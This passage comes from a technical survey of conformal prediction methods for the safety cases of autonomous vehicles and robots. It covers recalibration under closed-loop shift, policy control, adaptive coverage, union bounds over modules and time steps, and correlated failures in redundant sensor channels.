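where κ says how strongly a change in radius affects the other agents through the vehicle's behaviour. When the radius shrinks, the smallest solution is (q + κ r_old)/(1 + κ). In a simulation with six quadcopters, κ was 0.6, the starting radius 8 metres and the first measured threshold 1.31 metres. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6, or 3.82 metres. After five updates it was 1.02 metres.

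In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, recalibrating without this margin reduced coverage to almost zero in the early rounds, although the target was 90%. With the margin, coverage stayed at the target. The quadcopter test is weaker evidence that the margin is needed, because all the methods avoided every collision. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so they reacted little to the changes.

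*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar offset for feedback controllers. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the idea to teams of robots and treats each mission as one calibration case, so errors within a team don't need to be independent. If four of five robots must keep their errors within limits, the mission's score is the second-largest error.

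The weak point is that the closed-form update works only if κ is below 1. A pedestrian at the kerb may wait for a car at 31 km/h but cross in front of one at 30 km/h, so a tiny change in speed can move the pedestrian by several metres and push κ above 1. The method also needs a starting radius that is already safe. Its confidence level applies to each update separately. If each update has a 5% chance of an unlucky calibration, the union bound on the chance of at least one in 20 updates is 100%. Allowing 0.25% per update restores 95% confidence overall but makes the sets slightly larger.

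### Limiting how far a new policy may move

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a policy that is known to be safe and limit how much more often a new policy may choose any action. The controlled policy is

π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π_new(a | x), β π_safe(a | x) ),

where x is the situation, a the action and β the limit. Suppose a safe policy overtakes cyclists in 2% of encounters and a new one in 40%. With β = 5, the method caps overtaking at 10% and leaves waiting at 60%. After rescaling to 100%, the car overtakes in about 14% of encounters.

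The method checks whether that is acceptable using data from the safe policy. Overtaking is now 7.1 times as common, so each recorded overtake gets a weight of 7.1, and each recorded wait gets a weight of 0.87. The method adds one imaginary encounter with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss, then computes the weighted average loss. It raises β step by step and stops before this average exceeds α. Because the action probabilities are known, the method can correct for the policy's own changes without a model of how other road users respond.

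The guarantee holds on average over situations and calibration draws, and its bound includes an extra term for how much β would change if one calibration case were different. If the loss is 0 or 1 and α is 0.01%, an expected relative change of 1% adds about one percentage point to the bound, a hundred times α. Because of the imaginary encounter, meeting that α in the cyclist example also takes about 71,000 recorded encounters, even if none of them ended in harm.

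Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on choosing training data and designing sequences, with risk limits of 20% and above. They did not test it on vehicles. They assume that the distribution of situations stays stable, but in driving each action affects the next situation, so an engineer would have to treat a whole encounter as one decision. The probability ratios for the individual commands then multiply. If the new policy makes each of 55 successive commands 10% more likely, the whole series becomes about 190 times as likely. The method also needs policies that choose at random, because two deterministic planners that choose different actions have no usable ratio.

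### Fixing the policy before calibrating

The simplest way to handle closed-loop shift is to finish the policy first and then calibrate on the trajectories it produces. Geng and colleagues did this for a system with known dynamics. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) did it for unknown dynamics in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*. They train a model to predict the system's future states under the chosen policy, put conformal bounds around the predictions, and check from many starting states whether the bounds contain any unsafe states.

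If V of N random starting states pass the check, their theorem gives

P(safe) ≥ (V/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ).

Calibration used 1,000 trajectories and checking used 2,000, with α = 10% and δ = 5%. Even if all 2,000 starting states pass, the formula gives a certified safety probability of only 83%.

The theorem also assumes that coverage holds for every fixed starting state, while ordinary calibration provides it only on average. We can avoid this assumption by adding the probabilities of the two possible failures, since a trajectory can be unsafe only if its starting state fails the check or the trajectory leaves the bounds. With 95% confidence in the check, the failure probability is at most 3% + 10% = 13%, so using the weaker assumption barely raises the bound.

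In a pole-balancing simulation, Ma and colleagues could certify their policy for at least 50 time steps, while none of the policies they compared it with had a useful guarantee beyond 20. Some competing drone policies also scored well on safety, but only because the drone had learned to hover in place. Like Geng and colleagues' method, theirs requires new trajectories for each new policy.

### Long-run averages and the dangerous seconds

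Adaptive conformal prediction takes a different approach and adjusts the sets during operation. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, used it to steer a drone around a flying frisbee. After each prediction, the rule changes the working miscoverage level α_t:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t),

where e_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss makes the next sets larger and a correct prediction makes them slightly smaller. Over T steps, the share of misses is at most α + (α_0 + γ)/(Tγ), where α_0 is the starting level. This holds for any sequence of data, including one that the vehicle's own actions have changed.

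The researchers wanted to keep the drone safe with a chosen probability at every time step, but their theorem guarantees only the average over steps. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) describes average coverage as the weaker goal, because coverage at each step requires assumptions about the data. A rule that predicts "anywhere" in 19 frames and an empty set in the 20th achieves 95% average coverage without using any sensor data.

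The adaptive rule's misses can cluster when they are most dangerous. Suppose α and α_0 are 5%, γ is 0.01, and a car waits for 100 seconds behind a stopped vehicle. At ten frames a second, the car makes 1,000 predictions with zero error, and α_t climbs from 5% to 55%. The vehicle ahead then moves off and brakes unexpectedly. If the rule uses the last 1,000 errors, the sets can miss the vehicle's position in each of the next 40 frames, which gives the planner four seconds of wrong sets. The average miss rate is still only 40/1,040, or 3.8%, which is within the target.

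A small α does not solve this. In the earlier pedestrian example, an hour at ten frames a second contains 36,000 frames, and pedestrians appear in 200 of them (0.56%). The detector could therefore miss every pedestrian and still keep its average miss rate over all frames below 1%.

Newer versions have the same limitation. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) also controls a time average. *When World Models Lie* (2026) bounds, with a chosen probability, the share of missed steps within a single trajectory, which is closer to what a safety case needs. But the bound includes a term for the time the rule takes to adapt. With α = 5%, a step size of 0.05 and 50 time steps, that term adds 40 percentage points to the bound.

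In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) criticise the standard rule as "severity-blind" because it reacts the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. Their version enlarges the sets more after a severe violation and limits the long-run average cost as well as the frequency of violations. The larger correction still comes after the violation, which is too late if the violation is a fatal crash.

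An engineer could instead apply the rule once per encounter and count an encounter as a miss if any of its sets omits the truth. This would bound the long-run share of encounters with a miss, which is the right unit for a hazard rate, but not the probability of a miss in the next encounter. However, the vehicle would hardly be usable at the α that safety requires. With α = 0.01% and γ = 0.001, one miss pushes α_t below zero, and the set then contains every possible outcome for about the next 9,000 encounters.

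## Add up miscoverage across modules and time steps

Even if every prediction set has valid coverage on the data that the finished planner produces, the engineer still has to combine the guarantees. A vehicle relies on several modules, and each makes many predictions in one encounter. An action is known to be safe only if every set it depends on contains the true value, so the engineer must bound the probability that at least one set does not.

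### The union bound

Let A and B be the events that two sets leave out the truth. Adding their probabilities counts the cases in which both fail twice, so

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B).

Repeating this step for each further set gives

P(at least one miss) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_m

for m sets with miscoverage α₁ to α_m. The derivation doesn't use independence. The modules can share a camera, and the engineer can calibrate all of them on the same encounters.

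*Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* applies the bound to a robot's path among moving obstacles. The planner checks the robot's position at times t₀ to t_k and requires a confidence c_t that the robot is clear of every obstacle at time t. If the robot really is clear at each time with probability at least c_t, then

P(violation at any checked time) ≤ (1 − c₀) + (1 − c₁) + … + (1 − c_k).

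The proof uses the union bound. A path is unsafe if the robot is not clear at one or more checked times. Each of these failures has a probability of at most 1 − c_t, so the probability that the path is unsafe is at most the sum of these terms. For a constant miscoverage α, the paper simplifies the sum to kα, although there are k + 1 times from t₀ to t_k. The simplified bound still holds if the robot can confirm that it is safe at t₀. With α = 5% per check, the bound reaches 100% after 20 checks.

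The theorem covers only the checked times. If the robot and an obstacle approach each other at 8 m/s and the checks are 0.1 seconds apart, they can get up to 0.4 metres closer between checks than at the nearest check, so the planner needs that much extra clearance.

The theorem also assumes coverage at each time step. Conformal prediction provides this coverage if the engineer fixes the confidence levels in advance. The score is the largest prediction error over all obstacles, so one threshold covers all of them. The planner can then choose any path outside the enlarged obstacles. But the paper's long-range planner chooses the confidence levels together with the path, and may accept a lower level where the route is crowded. Marginal coverage does not prevent the failures of these lower-confidence sets from concentrating in crowded scenes.

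A smaller flaw is that the planner computes confidence as the share of calibration errors smaller than the distance to the nearest predicted obstacle. With 100 calibration trajectories, a location gets 100% confidence if that distance exceeds the largest error, although a new error can exceed the largest of 100 with a probability of up to 1/101. Over 50 such checks, the formula gives a total risk of zero, while the correct bound is about 50%. Dividing by n + 1 instead of n, the number of calibration trajectories, fixes this.

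### Where the slack comes from

The true probability of at least one miss can be far below the sum. The table compares the union bound with the exact probability in two cases.

| Events at 1% each | Union bound | If independent | If all fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 1% |
| 50 | 50% | 39.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% | 1% |

For ten events, proving independence would lower the bound by less than half a percentage point. The bound is exact if no two events ever happen together, and very loose if misses cluster. To see how loose, let N be the number of misses in an encounter. If each set misses exactly as often as permitted, the sum of the α's equals the expected value of N, and

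P(N ≥ 1) = E[N] / E[N | N ≥ 1].

The union bound is therefore too high by a factor equal to the average number of misses per encounter, counting only encounters with at least one miss. If a detector that loses a pedestrian usually loses them for 20 frames, adding up the per-frame miss probabilities overstates the probability of at least one miss by a factor of about 20.

The sum is the right calculation when any single miss could cause harm. Claiming that two redundant sensors rarely fail together requires evidence about how their failures are related, which the union bound does not provide.

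### Dividing a risk budget

An engineer usually starts with the permitted total, α, and divides it among the m events. If the shares are equal, each event gets α/m, and the minimum number of calibration cases rises from 1/α − 1 to m/α − 1. To be 95% confident that all the bounds hold for the calibration sets actually used, the engineer also has to divide δ, the permitted probability that an unlucky calibration set makes a bound fail, among the bounds.

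| Events sharing a total of 1% | Share of each | Cases for a finite threshold | Cases for 95% confidence overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 999 | 5,296 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9,999 | 76,006 |

Nearly all of the increase comes from dividing α. For a share of 0.1%, reducing δ from 5% to 0.5% raises the requirement only from 2,995 cases to 5,296, because the requirement depends on the logarithm of δ. The events can share calibration data, so 100 time steps need 9,999 trajectories in total.

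Rounding wastes some of the miscoverage budget, because a threshold can only be one of the n scores. Lindemann and colleagues note that if the scores have no ties, the coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1). Each event can therefore leave up to 1/(n+1) of its allotted miscoverage unused. Choosing shares that are whole multiples of 1/(n+1) avoids this waste.

Splitting the miscoverage budget equally is rarely best. In the invented example below, a detector's errors are seldom much larger than usual, while a trajectory predictor is occasionally very wrong. The planner adds both margins to the obstacle's size, and the total budget is 1%.

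| Detector's share | Predictor's share | Detector margin | Predictor margin | Total margin | Minimum cases (detector, predictor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.47 m | 6.32 m | 6.79 m | 111, 999 |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.53 m | 2.83 m | 3.36 m | 199, 199 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.69 m | 2.11 m | 2.80 m | 999, 111 |

The predictor should get most of the miscoverage budget, because its margin grows much faster than the detector's as its share shrinks. But the detector then needs 999 labelled cases instead of 199, so the best split also depends on which labels are easier to collect.

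The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 13* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, recommends fixing the split before calibration by using separate data to find the one that gives the smallest prediction sets on average. The lecture also describes thresholds that are valid for every α at once, which would let the engineer choose the split on the calibration data. That method adds a term of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), or 4.3 percentage points for n = 1,000 and δ = 5%. Reducing the term to 0.1 points takes about 1.8 million cases, so using separate data requires far fewer cases when α is small.

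The share of miscoverage allowed at each step can also vary over time. The short-range planner in the time-aware paper lowers its required confidence steadily over the planning horizon, because distant predictions are less accurate and high-confidence sets might leave no path. If confidence falls from 99% to 90% over 50 steps, the allowed miscoverages add up to about 280%, which gives no useful bound for the whole plan. The planner carries out only the first segment of each plan before replanning, so the high confidence at the start matters most, but the miscoverage allowed for that segment must be counted again each time it replans.

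*Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* divides the miscoverage budget over time and obstacles. It uses a slow, accurate predictor for the obstacles with the highest collision risk and a fast, rough one for others. It calibrates a separate radius for each predictor at each of H time steps, with miscoverage α/H. Covering M obstacles at once reduces each share to α/(HM). With the paper's α of 5%, 30 steps and all 40 obstacles, each share is about 0.004%, and calibration requires 23,999 obstacle trajectories.

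The paper uses only one of the two predictors for each obstacle, so it does not divide α between them. This is valid if the choice of predictor is unrelated to the error. However, the planner chooses by estimated risk, and the riskiest obstacles may be harder to predict than the average calibration trajectory. Requiring both predictors' sets to cover every obstacle solves this problem, since the planner can then use either set, but it halves each share of α.

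### Passing sets through a pipeline

Modules often take each other's outputs as inputs. Suppose one module classifies a road user, and a second predicts where a road user of that class will be in two seconds. If the classifier's set is {pedestrian, cyclist}, the software runs the predictor once for each class and combines the two sets of positions. The combined set can omit the true position only if the classifier's set omits the true class or the predictor's set for the true class omits the true position. By the union bound,

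P(true position is in the combined set) ≥ 1 − α₁ − α₂.

Here α₂ is the predictor's miscoverage when it receives the true class as input, as it did when the engineer calibrated it. The software runs the predictor on every candidate class, so it doesn't have to identify the true one.

If the software runs the predictor only on the classifier's best guess, calibration on true classes gives no guarantee when the guess is wrong. A best guess is a set with one member, and its miscoverage is the classifier's error rate. With α₂ = 1% and a classifier that is right 92% of the time, the bound on a miss is 8% + 1% = 9%, compared with 2% if the classifier passes sets with 99% coverage to the predictor. For a continuous quantity such as distance, the best guess is almost never exactly right, so the bound is 100%.

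The engineer can also calibrate the predictor on the classifier's actual guesses. The predictor's margin then includes the effect of classification errors, and α₂ alone bounds the misses. But the engineer has to recalibrate the predictor whenever the classifier changes.

The Pennsylvania lecture illustrates the difference with a system that retrieves text passages and has a language model answer questions from them. In one example, the question is when the Chicago Cubs last won baseball's World Series before 2016. The top passage mentions their appearance in 1945, and the model wrongly answers 1945. When the model reads every passage in the retrieval set, it answers 1945, 1907, 1908 and 2014. These answers include the correct year, 1908, but whoever uses the set must also consider the three wrong ones.

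*Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) extends this approach to whole neurosymbolic programs, which are ordinary code that calls neural networks, for example to count the people in a photo. The method calibrates each network separately and passes the prediction sets through the code, so that the final set contains the correct output with the required probability. The paper reports sets of reasonable size with the promised coverage on programs that take handwritten digits and everyday photos as input.

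*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with two of the same researchers, considers a program that counts how many of four handwritten digits are greater than 5. The prediction sets for the digits are {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. Running the program on all four combinations gives the output set {2, 3}, because only the second digit's ambiguity affects the count. The ambiguity between 6 and 9 disappears because both are greater than 5, so sets can also shrink along a pipeline.

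But the number of combinations grows quickly. Five images with four possible labels each already make 1,024. Ramalingam and colleagues avoid trying them all by using abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that replaces a set with a simpler description, such as an interval. Replacing the set {0, 8} with the interval from 0 to 8 keeps both labels, so the result still covers the truth, but it adds seven digits that were not in the set. In driving, if a pedestrian is on either the left or the right pavement, an interval that contains both positions also contains the lane between them, and the car would brake unnecessarily. When the whole program is known in advance, Ramalingam and colleagues reduce this imprecision by applying conformal prediction again at intermediate points.

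Passing a set through ordinary code preserves coverage only if the code gives the correct output for the true inputs. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, study networks that recognise several concepts in an image and then apply logical rules to them. If the concept sets have a total miscoverage of α, they prove that

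P(true label is in the final set) ≥ (1 − α) × r,

where r is the probability that the rules recover the true label when the set contains the true concepts. For example, a rule that treats crossing traffic as stopped whenever the car has a green light fails when somebody runs a red light. With α = 2% and r = 97%, the guaranteed coverage is 95%. A safety case therefore has to budget for wrong rules as well as for wrong perception.

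Bortolotti and colleagues also calibrate a set for the label directly and keep only the labels that appear in both sets. This intersection is smaller and logically consistent, but it excludes the true label if either set does, so its miscoverage is at most the sum of the two sets' miscoverage. The same bound applies when an engineer shrinks a camera's prediction set by intersecting it with a lidar's.

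### One score for a whole trajectory

For predictions over time, an engineer can avoid the union bound by making the whole trajectory one event. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, replace the T separate errors of a trajectory with a single score,

R = max(w₁R₁, w₂R₂, …, w_T R_T),

where R_t is the error at step t and w_t is a positive weight. They calibrate R in the usual way. If its threshold is C, then with probability at least 1 − α, the error at every step t is at most C/w_t. At α = 5% and 20 steps, the minimum number of trajectories for calibration falls from 399 to 19.

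The weights are necessary because errors grow with time. Suppose the error is typically about 0.2 metres at the first step and 0.8 metres at the last. With equal weights, the last step determines the score, and the first gets the same large radius. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, both weighted errors are 0.16. A threshold of 0.2 then gives a radius of 0.25 metres at the first step and 1 metre at the last.

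Cleaveland and colleagues choose the weights on a separate set of trajectories to minimise the (1 − α) quantile of R. The weights must add up to 1, or the optimiser could set them all to zero to shrink the score. To make the problem easy to solve, they replace the maximum with the inequalities R ≥ w_t R_t for every t. They then write the quantile as the solution of a small linear program and replace that program with its optimality conditions. Some of these conditions require one of two non-negative numbers to be zero, which makes the result a linear complementarity program. It has the same optimal value as the original problem and took 0.2 seconds to solve for pedestrian trajectories.

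The weights that minimise C may not be the best ones for a planner. Since the weights add up to 1 and each radius is C/w_t, minimising C means maximising the sum of 1/radius. This favours very small radii at early steps, even if later ones become large. An engineer who needs tight predictions two seconds ahead can use a different objective, because the coverage guarantee holds for any weights chosen without the second calibration set.

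The researchers compared their method with the union bound in two simulations, each with 100 random splits of the data and a target coverage of 95%.

| | Pedestrian position | Fighter jet altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps | 20 | 25 |
| Trajectories for choosing weights | 50 | 100 to 400 |
| Trajectories for calibration | 596 | 600 to 900 |
| Coverage with the union bound | 99.45% | 99.3% |
| Coverage with a single score | 95.58% | 95.3% |

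The single score gave smaller regions than the union bound in both simulations. The improvement was larger for pedestrians, which the researchers attribute to rare, very large prediction errors. The union bound must cover errors up to a much more extreme quantile, so a long tail enlarges its regions more.

The coverage figures also indicate where the union bound's slack came from. For pedestrians, each of the 20 steps had a 0.25% share of the 5% budget. With 646 calibration trajectories, the threshold at that level is the largest error in the data, which is exceeded 1/647 of the time on average, or 0.15%. These miss rates add up to 3.1% over the 20 steps, so rounding used 1.9 percentage points of the budget. Only 0.55% of trajectories contained a miss, so those that did had five or six missed steps on average. For the jet, the rounding loss was negligible, and trajectories with a miss had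 about seven missed steps out of 25. In both cases, most of the slack came from misses clustering in the same trajectories.

Using more trajectories to choose the weights leaves fewer for calibration. In the jet simulation, raising the number used for weights from 100 to 400 made the regions slightly smaller, but the standard deviation of coverage rose from 0.77 to 0.95 percentage points. When a safety case depends on the one threshold the manufacturer ships, less variable coverage may matter more than slightly smaller regions.

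Ma and colleagues use the same weighted score for their reachability bounds instead of what they call a "naive" union bound over time. The score can also be the maximum of one weighted error per module, if the same encounters have labels for every module. The union bound is still useful when those shared labels don't exist, for example when one supplier calibrates the detector and another calibrates the trajectory predictor.

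### Mistakes that invalidate the sum

A common mistake is to treat the frames of one trajectory as independent calibration cases. Suppose an engineer records 20 approaches of 50 frames each, and the error stays constant within each approach. The 1,000 scores seem enough for α = 1%, and the threshold is the 991st smallest. But the 50 largest scores all come from the worst approach, so the threshold is the largest of only 20 independent errors. A new approach exceeds it with probability 1/21, or 4.8%, and then every one of its frames is a miss. Using whole trajectories as cases, as Cleaveland and colleagues do, makes it clear that the sample size is 20.

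The δ's also add up across modules, as they do across policy updates, so ten bounds with 95% confidence each guarantee only 50% confidence overall. Even a single module can involve many bounds. The Pennsylvania lecture corrects a threshold for a change in how common each class is, which requires estimating d² + d frequencies for d classes. With ten classes, that is 110 estimates, and 95% confidence in each guarantees nothing about whether all of them hold at once. Dividing δ by 110 restores 95% confidence overall and makes each interval only about 1.5 times as wide.

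Total miscoverage is guaranteed to stay within the budget only if the number of events does not exceed the number the engineer planned for. If a 1% budget is split equally among five road users, each gets 0.2%, and a scene with 12 road users has a bound of 2.4%. The planner with two predictors computes its radii once, in advance, but the number of obstacles in view changes at every step, so it would need to use the largest number that can occur.

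A simpler solution is to use the largest error over all road users as the score and count each scene as one case. For the 30 steps in that experiment, this requires 599 scenes. Dividing over 40 obstacles required 23,999 trajectories, which also come from about 600 scenes if each contains 40 obstacles. Scoring whole scenes therefore needs no more recordings and avoids the doubtful assumption that people in the same crowd move independently. The guarantee still depends on calibration scenes being as crowded as those on the road.

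Encounters can also vary in length. Sets calibrated for the first 20 steps provide no guarantee at step 30 if the car is still in the junction, and long encounters may be the difficult ones. The engineer should calibrate for the longest permitted duration. This covers shorter encounters too, because sets that contain the truth at all 60 steps also contain it at the first 40.

Finally, a bound for one planning horizon does not apply to a whole mission. The planner with two predictors has a 5% failure limit for a horizon of 30 steps, but successful runs with the largest computing budget took about 175 steps on average. Even if the radii account for the number of obstacles, each step the robot takes has a failure allowance of 5%/30, and 175 steps add up to 29%. The measured failure rate was 3%, including runs in which the robot never reached its goal, but the theorem does not guarantee that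 rate.

For long missions, the sum may exceed 100%. A miscoverage of 0.1% per three-second horizon adds up to 120% over the 1,200 horizons in an hour. The expected number of misses is then at most 1.2 per hour, but the sum is no longer a useful bound on the probability of a miss. Reducing that bound to 10⁻⁵ per hour, the accident rate of an average German driver, would require at least 120 million calibration cases. If misses matter only during the five pedestrian encounters in an hour, and each encounter has a single score, the minimum falls to about 500,000.

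## Test whether errors occur together

The union bound holds whether or not errors are related, so an engineer who adds up miss rates can ignore dependence. That is safe only where any single error can cause harm. Many vehicles have redundant channels, each a complete path from sensor to detection that can trigger the brakes by itself. A collision then requires every channel to miss the pedestrian, so the engineer needs the probability that they all miss at once.

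Separate coverage guarantees say little about that probability. If two channels miss with probabilities α₁ and α₂, then

max(0, α₁ + α₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(α₁, α₂).

Two events must overlap if their probabilities add up to more than 100%, and they cannot happen together more often than the rarer one happens at all. For two channels that each miss 1% of pedestrians, the limits are 0 and 1%. The position between them depends on the correlation ρ between the misses. For equal miss rates p,

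P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Relation between the misses | At least one channel misses | Both channels miss |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 2% | 0% |
| Independent | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Correlation of 0.1 | 1.891% | 0.109% |
| Always together | 1% | 1% |

If the two channels miss independently, multiplying their miss rates gives a 0.01% probability that both miss. A correlation of 0.1 makes joint misses 11 times as common, but slightly lowers the probability that at least one channel misses.

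Both structures can occur in one car. If either channel can trigger the brakes, the car misses a pedestrian only when both channels do, but it brakes unnecessarily when either one detects a phantom. Collisions therefore become more frequent if the channels tend to miss the same pedestrians, while unnecessary braking becomes less frequent if they tend to detect the same phantoms.

Without evidence about how often both channels miss together, the engineer can claim only that the probability of a joint miss is at most min(α₁, α₂). The second channel then improves the safety case only if α₂ is less than α₁.

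### Misses that persist across frames

The same problem arises over time when a system tolerates isolated misses. Suppose a hazard occurs only if the detector misses five frames in a row, the detector misses 1% of frames, and an encounter lasts 40 frames. If misses are independent, the probability of missing five given frames is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. About four encounters in a billion would then contain such a run.

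Salay and colleagues give two causes of a wrong position estimate for an oncoming car. Precipitation disturbs each frame separately, so they treat the errors as independent. A reflective car surface distorts the measurement for as long as the car is in view. Their safety-case template therefore lets the engineer use a different formula for each condition when calculating error sequences from single-frame errors.

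The table shows how much the pattern matters when the detector misses 1% of frames in every case.

| Pattern of misses | Encounters with five in a row |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.00000036% |
| Each miss has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame | 1.2% |
| Each miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame | 2.9% |
| Misses come in blocks of exactly five frames | 8% |
| Misses last for the whole encounter | 1% |

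In the worst case, 8% of encounters are hazardous. An encounter has 0.4 missed frames on average, and a hazardous one needs at least five, so at most 0.4/5 of encounters can be hazardous, regardless of how the misses depend on each other. Complete persistence gives a lower rate because it concentrates the misses in fewer encounters.

A few persistent misses can also cause most of the crashes in the stopped-car example, which assumed independent frames and gave a bound of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per approach. Suppose the detector misses one stopped car in 1,000 in every frame. Those cars alone add 10⁻³ crashes per approach, ten times the original bound, or 0.08 crashes per hour. They would account for only one or two of the 77 missed frames in the test of ordinary scenes, so the frame miss rate would not reveal them.

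Even rain produces independent errors only while its intensity stays the same. Suppose the detector misses 10% of frames in heavy rain, which makes up 5% of driving, and about 0.5% otherwise. The average is still about 1%, but the probability of missing five given frames is 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 5,000 times what it would be if the errors were independent. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) also use heavy rain to show why a single failure probability can mislead, and they estimate a separate one for each situation.

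Popov and colleagues model how long a hazard stays overlooked instead of multiplying the error probabilities of individual frames. At their rate for fast driving on open road, an overlooked hazard stays overlooked for at least half a second (five frames at ten frames per second) 54% of the time.

### Why separately built channels fail together

Software engineers studied this problem long before neural networks were common. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that the cost of writing several versions limited its use. Interest has revived because language models can write extra versions cheaply.

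Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, developed a model of what happens when such versions fail on the same input. Let θ(x), the difficulty of input x, be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. If two teams work independently, both versions fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

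P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The variance is never negative, so joint failures are at least as frequent as that product, and more frequent unless every input is equally difficult. This can happen even if the teams share no code, data or ideas.

Suppose a tenth of encounters take place at night, and two detectors each miss 10% of pedestrians at night and none by day, so each has an overall miss rate of 1%. Even if their misses at night are independent, both miss in 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, of encounters. This is ten times the product of their overall miss rates, and the correlation between their misses is 0.09.

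If the two channels use different methods, they may find different inputs difficult. The variance then becomes the covariance of the two difficulties:

P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

If one channel tends to do well where the other does badly, the covariance is negative and the joint failure rate is lower than the product of the channels' individual failure rates. This is a reason to combine different sensors instead of training a second network on the same camera images.

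In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether 27 separately written versions of a program failed independently. Across one million tests, versions failed together substantially more often than independence predicts. After supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, Knight and Leveson stressed in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. Their result rules out multiplying the versions' failure rates to calculate how often they fail together, but a vote among the versions can still be more reliable than a single version.

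For hardware, engineers often use a beta-factor model, which assumes that a share β of each channel's failures has a common cause that disables both channels. With equal failure rates p,

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

At p = 1% and β = 10%, this gives a 0.108% probability that both channels fail, almost the same as with a correlation of 0.1. The common-cause term matters more as the channels become more reliable. In a digital controller that Portinale and Bobbio (2013) analyse, each of two power supplies has a 12.6% probability of failing within 400,000 hours. Setting β to 10% raises the probability that both fail from 1.6% to 2.5%. For two channels that each have a 0.01% probability of failing, the same β makes a double failure about 1,000 times as likely.

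The model is simple, but β must be estimated separately. Maintenance records can provide an estimate for pumps or relays, but a new pair of neural networks has no such records.

### The case for redundant sensors

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that feeding camera, radar and lidar into one model of the surroundings provides redundancy without independence. With two separate sensing subsystems, both would have to fail at the same time for sensing to fail. The driving-technology company Mobileye applies this idea by using only cameras in one subsystem and only radar and lidar in the other.

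Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives the mathematical argument. The target is at most 10⁻⁹ safety-critical sensing mistakes per hour. Testing this directly would take more than a billion hours, about as much as 3.3 million cars drive in a year. The paper instead proposes three subsystems and a majority vote, and assumes that any two of them satisfy

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs).

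The paper calls this one-sided c-approximate independence. A wrong vote requires at least two subsystems to err, and there are three possible pairs. If each subsystem has a miss rate of at most p, the system misses with probability at most 3cp². The same bound applies to phantoms, so the total is at most 6cp². For c = 1, a p of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ meets the target, and the paper concludes that around 10⁵ examples per subsystem are enough, rather than 10⁹.

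The saving depends on c. When the miss rates are equal, c is 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p. At this p, a correlation ρ of 0.1 makes c about 7,700, so the bound is about 7,700 times the target. Keeping c below 10 requires a correlation of at most about 0.0001.

The paper argues for a small c from the physics of the sensors. Bad weather impairs cameras but not radar, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but it tends to make the camera miss objects and the lidar report objects that aren't there. These are good reasons to expect a low correlation, but they don't establish one as low as 0.0001. A pedestrian hidden behind a van may be invisible to all three sensors.

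On its safety page, Mobileye now describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it, which is the formula for full independence. In *AV safety demands true redundancy*, the company says validating the subsystems separately can take tens of thousands of hours instead of millions.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli had already rejected this kind of reasoning for software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical systems need, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

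*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test …?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) calculates how much redundancy could reduce the data needed for testing. Under the paper's most favourable assumptions, directly proving that a perception system is sufficiently safe takes 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Using two subsystems with independent errors reduces this to 52 million, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.01, the number rises to 37 billion.

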